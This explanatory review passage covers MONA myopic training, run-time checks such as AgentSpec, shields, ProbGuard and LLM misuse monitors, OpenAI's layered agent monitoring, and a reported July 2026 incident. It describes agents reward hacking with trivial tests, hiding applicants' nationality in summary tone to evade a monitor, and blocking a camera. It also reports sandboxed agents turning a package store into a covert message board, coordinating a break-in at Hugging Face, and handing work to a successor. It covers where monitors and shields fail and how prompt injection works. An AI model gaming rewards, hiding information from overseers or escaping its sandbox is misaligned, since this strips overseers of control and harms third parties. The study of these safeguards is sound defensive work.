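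Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully when he knows more than Arthur does. Suppose Hugh knows whether a bridge will collapse, while Arthur thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Hugh gives 1 point to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead deducts 1,000 points for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 1 point for waiting needlessly, driving has an expected rating of −10 and waiting has one of −0.99, so Arthur waits.

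Arthur likewise builds a successor, or rewrites his own decision procedure, only if Hugh would rate that step highly. The rule needs no definition of a successor, but Hugh has to understand what the new agent will do. Christiano's biggest open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent like Arthur without goal-directed processes inside it, such as one used to predict Hugh's ratings.

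### Two training objectives

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). "Myopic" means short-sighted. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ,aᵢ) + E[Σⱼ γʲ⁻ⁱ · r(sⱼ,aⱼ)], for j = i+1, i+2, …, T

where T is the last step. MONA trains it to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ,aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

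Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes the sum over later steps. In the experiments, the agent finishes whole tasks, and each recorded trajectory is then cut into one-step pieces before the network is updated, so a reward in one piece can't reinforce an action in another.

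For example, suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rates the tests, and the agent earns points when the program passes them. Trivial tests are easy to pass, so writing them helps the agent earn more points in the next step. With γ = 0.9, the two objectives compare as follows.

| First step | Rating of the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary objective at step 1 | MONA objective at step 1 |
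|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.54 = 1.34 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.90 = 1.60 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. At the second step, the MONA agent still tries to pass whatever tests it has, so it writes the best program it can.

MONA trains the agent to prefer thorough tests over trivial ones as long as the overseer rates them higher, even if the overseer doesn't notice that the trivial tests are a trick. If it rates both at 0.8, MONA doesn't train the agent to prefer either. If it rates the trivial tests at 0.85, perhaps because simple tests contain fewer mistakes, MONA too trains the agent to write them.

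Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to something that counts toward its objective. In ordinary training, every later state and reward lies on such a path, but under MONA only the action's immediate result and its two rewards do. One of those rewards is the approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better than it is.

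### Tests and loan applications

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

The first environment resembles the example above. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a small Python problem, and a second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct. The agent then wrote the program and earned points for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The prompt told the agent to act as a "bad programmer", because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

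After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests they had never seen.

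This result also depended on the agent's starting habits. MONA had removed the large reward for trivial tests but left a small one. The rating gave no credit for variety, so ten copies of one easy test could have earned full marks under MONA too. The MONA agent kept writing varied tests, some of them wrong, even though easier ones would have scored slightly better.

In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A monitor deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

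The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $355 a year more than she spent. When the application called her Welsh, which meant "accept", the agent wrote a summary praising her low debt. When the researchers changed only that word to "English", the agent wrote a summary warning that her margin needed "careful consideration". Swapping nationalities this way sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's, which stayed at about 0.4.

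In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention it before training, so the hidden code was easier to learn than an open statement. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the hiding, but it also didn't detect the hidden code.

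### The blocked camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

The researchers set the approval using the values of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Under those values, a detour to block the camera wastes time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final figures from the team's released data. After training with PPO, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

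An agent might avoid cheating just because it never happens to try it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch.

The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but they helped when the approval was poor. When the ratings had a lot of random noise, the one-step agent often failed the task, while an agent with a somewhat longer horizon could complete it without cheating. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. But a designer who doesn't know how many steps a trick takes can't use this result to choose the horizon.

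A fourth environment gave no clear result, because ordinary training didn't produce any stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to show that they could pay a lot, but they ended up competing normally under both methods.

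### The cost in performance

MONA almost always earns less measured reward, because it doesn't maximize the total. In the loan task, the designers lost nothing they wanted, since the extra reward came from nationality. In other tasks, the agent may lose strategies that really are better. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder. An overseer judging it on the spot would probably have rated it low, and a MONA agent would have learned not to play it.

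The agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If the approval equals the value that an expert's policy would achieve after the agent's action, an agent trained with MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert in every state. It improves on the expert one step at a time, whereas an agent that only imitates the expert doesn't improve at all.

The researchers had much more capable systems in mind and did not recommend MONA for those of 2025, whose tricks developers could still detect and correct. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, doubts that MONA will work for the more capable systems and rejects it mainly because he expects the resulting agents to be too weak. He also points out that much of language model training already resembles MONA. When people rate a chatbot's responses one at a time, for example, the chatbot gains little from long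 plans. Byrnes expects developers to give up this protection if training over longer horizons produces more capable models.

This seems to be the most serious practical objection. The three environments are too small to resolve it, because two have only two steps and the third is a toy grid. Published follow-up experiments are scarce, and none tests MONA on the long tasks that language-model agents now do.

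### Approval that depends on the outcome

More accurate ratings could reduce this drawback, but ratings that predict later rewards too well bring back the incentive that MONA removed. In the example with the tests, suppose the overseer adds the discounted reward that the program will earn. The thorough tests then score 0.8 + 0.54 = 1.34 and the trivial ones 0.7 + 0.90 = 1.60. These are the same totals as in ordinary training, so the one-step agent writes trivial tests.

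Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. They present this as evidence that short-sighted training can be competitive. But if the original reward has a loophole, that policy will exploit it. To prevent this, the approval has to differ from the actual future reward wherever that reward is wrong.

The researchers demonstrated the problem in the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, instead of asking a model to rate it, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to encode the nationality in the summary's tone again, and the frozen copy picked it up. Unlike the rollouts in impact penalties, this rollout brought in a later reward that the designers didn't trust.

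The researchers list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help the agent finish the task | still depends on the overseer's judgment |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | the predictor may count on a trick without revealing it |
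| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result | the agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the result | the same as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, and the frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth. For a prediction market, the researchers imagine traders who notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary. The traders would correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

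Heath tested what happens when the overseer has to learn its ratings. He trained one simple classifier to predict intended behavior in Camera Dropbox and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath says, an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. His classifiers had learned from labeled examples of cheating, so even a better result wouldn't have tested whether MONA prevents tricks that the overseer can't recognize.

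### Harm that earns no reward

MONA prevents plans in which an agent takes a step because it leads to a later reward. Many delayed harms don't come from such plans, because nobody gains from the harm. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for clearing a vase off a table. It can put the vase on a conveyor belt and earn the point immediately, or carry it to a shelf and earn the point one step later. If it uses the belt, the vase breaks two steps later and the robot loses 5 points.

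Under ordinary training with γ = 0.9, the belt is worth 1 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.05 and the shelf is worth 0.9, so the robot learns to use the shelf. MONA ignores the later loss. The belt earns 1 point now and the shelf earns 0, so the robot uses the belt unless the overseer's approval for carrying the vase to the shelf is more than 1 point higher than its approval for using the belt. Short-sighted training can therefore make delayed damage more likely when the later rewards would have reflected it. To prevent the damage, the overseer has to foresee that the vase will break, and the method doesn't help it do so.

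The same applies to subagents. A MONA agent gains nothing from what a subagent earns later, so training gives it no reason to spend ten steps building one in secret. But if the overseer thinks a background program is a sensible way to finish the job, it will approve the launch. Any harm the program then causes doesn't affect the rating the launch has already received.

The designer also has to decide how much the agent may do in one step, such as one message or one web request. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be too small to have an unacceptable effect by itself. That is hard for an agent that can start programs, because one short command can set off days of work.

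MONA does not address tricks that fit into a single step. In some runs of the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent wrote a long list of special cases, one for each test, instead of solving the problem. In the final version, the penalty for length removed the incentive to do this. They argue that people can detect such tricks more easily than plans spread over many steps, which is plausible if the steps are small.

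### Plans that training didn't reward

Removing an incentive from one stage of training doesn't remove goals that the agent already has. A language model may have picked up long-term aims from the human writing it learned from before reinforcement learning, or from other training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might reason about its own situation and take a single step that commits its future selves to those aims. MONA wouldn't reward the agent for the plan's later success, but it wouldn't discourage the step either unless the overseer rated it badly.

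The agent may also begin a multi-step trick by accident, because the first step looks good for some other reason. Once it is in a position to cheat, the last step may earn reward immediately. The researchers therefore offer no proof that MONA rules out any class of multi-step tricks, although they think an agent is much less likely to find one by accident than by searching for it.

An agent that cares only about its own reward can have other reasons to take the future into account. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a series of episodes, each with its own agent and two buttons. One button gives the current agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from it and gives the previous agent 10. If each agent expects the next to choose as it does, pressing the second button seems to be worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. The agents together then follow a policy that extends over many episodes, even though each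 is selfish and short-sighted.

Selection outside the training algorithm can also favor long plans. *Non-myopia stories* describes a developer who trains 100 stamp-collecting agents and updates each of them every 10 days, using only its recent results. Every 50 days, the developer replaces the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. An agent that uses the first 10 days to prepare for the next 40 may do badly in the first update and still be among the best on day 50. The post cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer loop of this kind sometimes made agents less short-sighted. A company could unintentionally favor long plans in the same way if it trained several agents with MONA and released the one that had earned the most after a month.

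## What run-time checks on language-model agents can catch

MONA and the impact penalties change what an agent learns or plans. A company that rents a language-model agent usually can't control its training, but it can have a second program check each tool call, such as a request to run a command or send a message, before the call runs.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to email its customers about a sale. The agent exports the customer list to a file, writes the message, writes a short script that sends it to everyone in the file, and schedules the script for nine tomorrow morning. Then it reports that it has finished. The shop's one rule is that people who have unsubscribed must not get advertising.

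A check that reads only the last tool call finds a request to run a script at nine. The call includes no recipients, so nothing in it breaks the rule. A check that covers the whole trajectory could detect that the agent exported the whole list and never removed the people who had unsubscribed.

But suppose the agent did remove them, and the shop's database overwrites the file with the full list at midnight. The record of the agent's actions then looks fine, and only a check that predicts what happens overnight can find the problem. Whichever check the shop uses, its last chance to block the script is at the scheduling call, because the script will run tomorrow without another tool call from the agent.

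### Rules for single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the language model to reconsider. The shop could write a rule that asks an employee whenever the agent schedules a job that sends mail.

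A rule's conditions can refer to the situation as well as the action. In one test, a household robot fills a mug with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and tries to pour the water on it. The first three steps are harmless. A rule stops the fourth because the laptop isn't on a list of things that may get wet. That single rule covered 96 of the 250 risky household tasks. It works because the action does harm immediately. If the robot left the mug on the edge of a shelf above the laptop, the designer would need another rule.

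In tests with ten kinds of household hazard, adding rules cut the share of risky instructions the agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. If a rule requires asking a person, the agent also has to wait for the answer.

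The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). In two categories the rules flagged nothing, but the researchers found that the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without those two categories the rate is 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless.

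These are good results for risks that somebody has already described, since the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same categories they tested. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the examples caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some of o1's rules were too narrow or too broad. One protected only the system files named in the examples, and another banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

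The shop's rule about scheduled mail has a similar problem. It requires an employee to approve every mailing, because the scheduling call alone doesn't show which mailings are harmful. To identify those, the check also needs information about what the agent did with the list.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and end the program before it takes a forbidden one. Some of these rules require the monitor to remember earlier steps. In his first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor has to keep track of whether the program has read one.

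The shop could use a monitor like this to record whether the agent had exported the customer list and whether it had since removed the people who unsubscribed. The monitor would block the scheduling call if the agent had exported the list but not yet removed those people.

Even with unlimited memory, such a monitor can enforce only rules that meet two conditions. First, whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. "The agent's messages must reveal nothing about the secret file" fails this condition, because it depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Second, every violation must become certain after a finite number of steps, so that no later step could repair it.

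The second requirement is that for every forbidden run σ, there is some i such that every possible continuation of σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, is also forbidden. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties.

A run-time monitor can't detect violations of the rule "Every job is eventually ended." Even if a job has been running for a year, somebody may still end it tomorrow, so no step the monitor checks can show that the agent has broken the rule.

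"Every job ends within an hour" is a safety property, because a job still running after 60 minutes has broken the rule. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce every safety property by stopping the program. He considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The clock keeps running after the program stops, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

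The one-hour rule is therefore enforceable only if stopping the agent also ends the job. If the agent has handed the job to the operating system's scheduler, a monitor that stops only the agent leaves the job running, and it can run past the hour. This is the problem of the helper that keeps running after its maker is shut down, here in ordinary office software. A monitor that can end jobs itself is more powerful, and could even end every job after a while, so that none runs forever.

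A designer can also enforce a stricter rule than the one they want. For example, the monitor could refuse any job without a built-in time limit. But a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks every action satisfies every safety property.

A rule's definition must also cover every way of breaking it. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the designer has to find them all. For the shop, a rule about sending mail has to cover scripts and scheduled jobs as well as the agent's email tool.

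Schneider's monitors use only the steps the program has taken so far. He deliberately left out information about what the program might do next, and he considered it an open question how much that information would add.

### Acting before it is too late

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* adds a model of the agent's surroundings, so the shield can block an action that might make a violation unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for instance, has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

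The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 liters. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in each second, and up to 1 liter flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve at 94 liters breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 liters may flow in and none may flow out. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 93 liters.

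The method finds such limits by treating control of the tank as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The game has 602 states, and a program computes in advance the set W of all states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W.

The shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation. Its guarantee depends on the model of those surroundings, which can be coarse but must allow for everything that can really happen. If the shop's model leaves out the midnight update, the guarantee doesn't cover that update.

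Even with the update in the model, the shield might let the agent schedule the mailing, because the agent could still avoid a violation by cancelling the job before nine. At the last possible moment, the shield would block every action except cancelling the job.

That works if the agent and the shield are still running at 8:59. If the agent's session ends this evening, the critical action is ending the session while the job is pending, so the shield has to block that instead. If the shield's designer didn't account for sessions ending, the shield would approve the scheduling call and no longer be running when the job needed to be cancelled.

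The one-step AUP penalty failed in a similar way with the off switch, because it relied on a later action that the real agent wasn't going to take. A shield can force the agent to take that action, but only while the shield still controls the agent.

### When a permitted action is too risky

A shield blocks actions based on what could happen, regardless of how likely it is. If nobody could cancel the mailing, the shield would block it even if the chance of a violation were one in a million. A check based on probabilities can allow small risks and block large ones.

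Suppose the database overwrites the file on 30% of nights. If it does, there is a 90% chance that the script emails people who have unsubscribed, because one time in ten an employee notices and cancels the job. If the database leaves the file alone, nothing goes wrong. The risk of scheduling the job is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.27

If the shop accepts a risk of at most 0.2, the check blocks the scheduling call, although the call itself breaks no rule.

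This method resembles the inaction rollouts in impact penalties, because both judge an action by the states that are likely to follow it, but a rollout penalty subtracts what would have happened anyway. Suppose an employee has already scheduled a similar mailing with a risk of 0.25, and the agent's job would raise the total to 0.27. A rollout penalty would count only the extra 0.02. A check with a fixed limit of 0.2 would block the agent's job, along with everything else the agent tried to do while the employee's mailing was pending, unless the action lowered the risk.

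An inaction rollout also assumes that the agent stays idle after the action, while a predictive check can use the agent's actual habits. If the agent usually looks at the file again before a mailing goes out, the risk is lower than 0.27.

A predictive check also needs to account for actions already under way. Suppose the agent schedules five mailings, each with an independent risk of 0.15. Each is below the limit by itself, so a check that considers only the newest mailing would approve all five, even though two together have a risk of 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28 and all five have a risk of about 0.56.

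### Learning the risks from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tests a check that estimates these probabilities from recorded runs. The designer first describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The situation is unsafe if the stove is on and the robot has been away too long. This can happen without any single dangerous action, for example if the robot turns on the stove to boil water and then goes to the front door to fetch a package.

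The program counts how often the recorded runs moved from each combination of facts to every other. In the researchers' example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen with the stove off" ended with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 0.17. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

The program uses this model to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. The shop allows a risk of at most 0.2, so θ = 0.8. Its mailing has a 0.73 chance of staying safe, so the program would intervene.

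The researchers tried the check on a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the check predicted trouble, it stopped the agent in most settings, but in one it added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent continue.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
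| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting made the agent much safer, but mostly by preventing it from finishing anything. Warning the agent seems a better compromise, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks, but it relies on the agent responding sensibly to the warning.

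AgentSpec's rules reduced completion by only about four percentage points on the same benchmark, but that figure was for safe tasks alone, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Warning times and false alarms

The researchers also tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. The car's software doesn't use a language model, but the check needs only a record of what the car does. The check gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, though how useful the warnings were depended heavily on the threshold.

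| Threshold θ | Warning time before the violation | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the check intervenes only if it estimates the probability of a violation at more than 70%. That avoided false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the check takes to run. At θ = 0.7, the warnings came earlier, but the check also flagged every safe run.

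With θ = 0.3, the shop's risk of 0.27 wouldn't trigger an alarm, and the shop's own threshold of 0.8 is stricter than the one that flagged every safe drive. Probabilities may be easier to estimate in a mailing system than in traffic, but the example shows that a limit that looks reasonable can be useless in practice.

More data might help. The researchers used only 30 recorded runs for each driving scenario and each household task. They calculate that a formal guarantee that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and that a stronger guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and about 100,000. But they attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and only partly to estimation errors.

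Speed is less of a problem. Computing the probability took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. With the answers stored in advance, the check took less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model can give wrong estimates if its description of the current state omits something that matters later, such as delayed effects. More data wouldn't fix this, because the description would still omit the same facts.

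Suppose the shop has records of 100 mailings. In 10 of them, the list still included people who had unsubscribed, so each of those mailings had a 0.9 chance of a violation. The other 90 were safe. If the description records only that a job is scheduled, the model gives every mailing a risk of 0.09, and the check approves them all. If the description also records whether the agent cleaned the list, the model gives the risky mailings their true risk of 0.9, and the check blocks them. The designer has to know in advance that whether the list was cleaned matters.

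### One message or the whole history

Language models can also serve as monitors, so the designer doesn't have to list the relevant facts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors that read only the agent's current message with monitors that read the whole conversation. They used about 6,200 transcripts of two kinds. In the first, the user splits a task into parts that look harmless separately. In the second, known as prompt injection, a tool returns text containing someone else's instructions, such as an email telling the agent to do something its user never asked for.

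For split tasks, the harmless transcripts used for comparison contain ordinary requests. For prompt injection, they contain the same planted instructions as the harmful transcripts, but the agent ignores the instructions and finishes its user's task.

The monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. The researchers allowed it to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. These results use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor.

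| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged on time | Injections flagged | Injections flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole history, judging the overall intent | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| The whole history, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations selected from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

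On split tasks, memory reduced the share of missed cases from 22% to between 4% and 7%. The single-message monitor still did fairly well, perhaps because the agent's messages in this benchmark usually include some reasoning along with the tool call. A monitor that received only the tool calls would have less information.

More context didn't help the monitor that looked for harmful intent in the conversation as a whole. It couldn't meet the 10% limit for injections. Even at its best setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts, because planted instructions look just as bad when the agent ignores them. The monitor did much better when prompted to use the history as background and judge only what the agent was currently doing.

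The shop's monitor should therefore consider the earlier export when it evaluates the scheduling call, but it shouldn't raise an alarm just because the conversation mentions unsubscribed customers.

### Flagging at the right moment

A flag counts as on time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the tool call that completes the goal. In one transcript, the agent agrees to send a deceptive email at message 25 and completes the user's goal at message 68, so a first flag is on time if it comes after message 25 and no later than message 68. The median window was ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections.

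Almost all of the mistimed flags on split tasks came too early, often while the agent was still preparing. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent that hasn't done anything harmful. But if the task later turns harmful, an early flag seems a much smaller problem than a late one. When the researchers allowed four extra messages before the window, the share of split tasks flagged on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

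A monitor that becomes suspicious early can flag an agent that would have behaved well. The researchers made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the language models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions.

Even the 10% limit on false positives is generous in practice. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks and one in a thousand is harmful. A monitor that catches 94% of the 100 harmful tasks would also flag up to 9,990 harmless ones, so somebody would have to review over a hundred harmless tasks for each harmful one caught.

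The benchmark has other limits. A single language model wrote the agents' messages and all the tool results. Other models labeled the message where the agent first committed to harm in the split tasks, and when two of them labeled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5%. The researchers also picked the best threshold using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false alarms. When they fixed the threshold in advance, the on-time rate for split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

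Reading everything also takes more computation, because these monitors have to run a language model repeatedly over a conversation that keeps getting longer. With the locally run models, the researchers averaged five scores for each message they checked, and the method that selects quotations needs a second step for each message. AgentSpec's rules take only a few milliseconds.

The benchmark's timing measure doesn't fit tomorrow's mailing very well. The window would close at the scheduling call, so a flag an hour later would count as too late, even though an employee would still have most of the day to cancel the job. If the midnight update causes the problem, the agent may never write a message that a monitor could fairly call harmful.

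### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when the company's staff used a model trained for long-running tasks. Its existing, shorter tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole trajectories. Before restoring limited access, it also gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

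By October 2026, OpenAI was using several layers of monitoring for its internal agents. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. Activation probes are small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, so they don't depend only on what the model writes.

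Such an arrangement can keep false alarms manageable if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged. For example, suppose the first layer flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones, and the second does the same with the actions it receives. If their mistakes are independent, the two layers together flag 81% of the harmful actions and only 1% of the harmless ones. But a harmful action escapes if either layer misses it, so the first layer has to be sensitive.

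OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people look for weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that outside testers found gaps in the July 2026 system, when changes were still in progress. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) treats monitoring during training and internal use as one of several sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

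An alarm is useful only if somebody can still act on it, so a delayed effect can be easier to deal with than an immediate one. An alarm ten minutes after the agent sends the sale email is too late, but if the agent schedules the email for nine the next day, the same alarm leaves hours to correct the list. This works only if the alarm identifies the scheduled job and the person who receives it has the authority to cancel the job.

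## Work that language-model agents leave running

An employee can cancel the shop's mailing only if they know that the agent scheduled it. The agent might not mention the job in its final report, and a monitor that reads the agent's tool calls receives no more of them after the agent finishes.

In each turn, a language-model agent receives a request, calls tools until it considers the work done, and then stops. Its changes outside the conversation remain, and some continue to have effects.

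| What the agent leaves | Example in the shop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | a script that sends the sale email at nine | somebody deletes it from the scheduler |
| Background process | a program that writes to every new customer | somebody stops the program |
| Code that runs later | a change to the checkout page | somebody reverses the change |
| Stored note | a file that tells the next session to skip the unsubscribe check | somebody deletes it before an agent reads it |
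| Message | a request to a supplier's agent | the sender can't take it back once the other agent has acted on it |
| Helper agent | a second agent that answers customers' replies | it finishes, runs out of budget, or somebody stops it |
| Access | a new account or password | somebody revokes it |

A script follows its code every time it runs. A note has no effect until an agent reads it, and its effect then depends on that agent. Helper agents are the hardest to predict because they react to events and can leave further work running.

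### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case began at OpenAI as a test of hacking ability. The main accounts are an OpenAI technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models independently of their developers.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit it and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. But they could all fetch software from the same package store, and some found that they could leave text there.

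Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents' practice of leaving notes in the package store grew out of a leftover file. On May 8, during a training run, an agent that couldn't open the files for its task tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents began to find such notes on May 13 and added their own. None of them had to start a helper, because the notes were still there when the next agent arrived.

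OpenAI took the store offline on July 5 and replaced it with a fresh copy the next day, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI points out that the research model behind most of these agents had been in training while the first board existed. That training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to think of the idea, and replacing the store did not undo what the model had learned.

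### A successor that nobody built

The agent that started the main board in July called itself PHASEONE10841 and had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so that it could "take over research". The new agent called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor and began assigning work. METR estimates that the new agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

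OpenAI had launched both PHASEONE10841 and this successor, and PHASEONE10841 only posted a file. So a rule that an agent may build only successors that people can correct, like the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues, wouldn't have applied to the handover.

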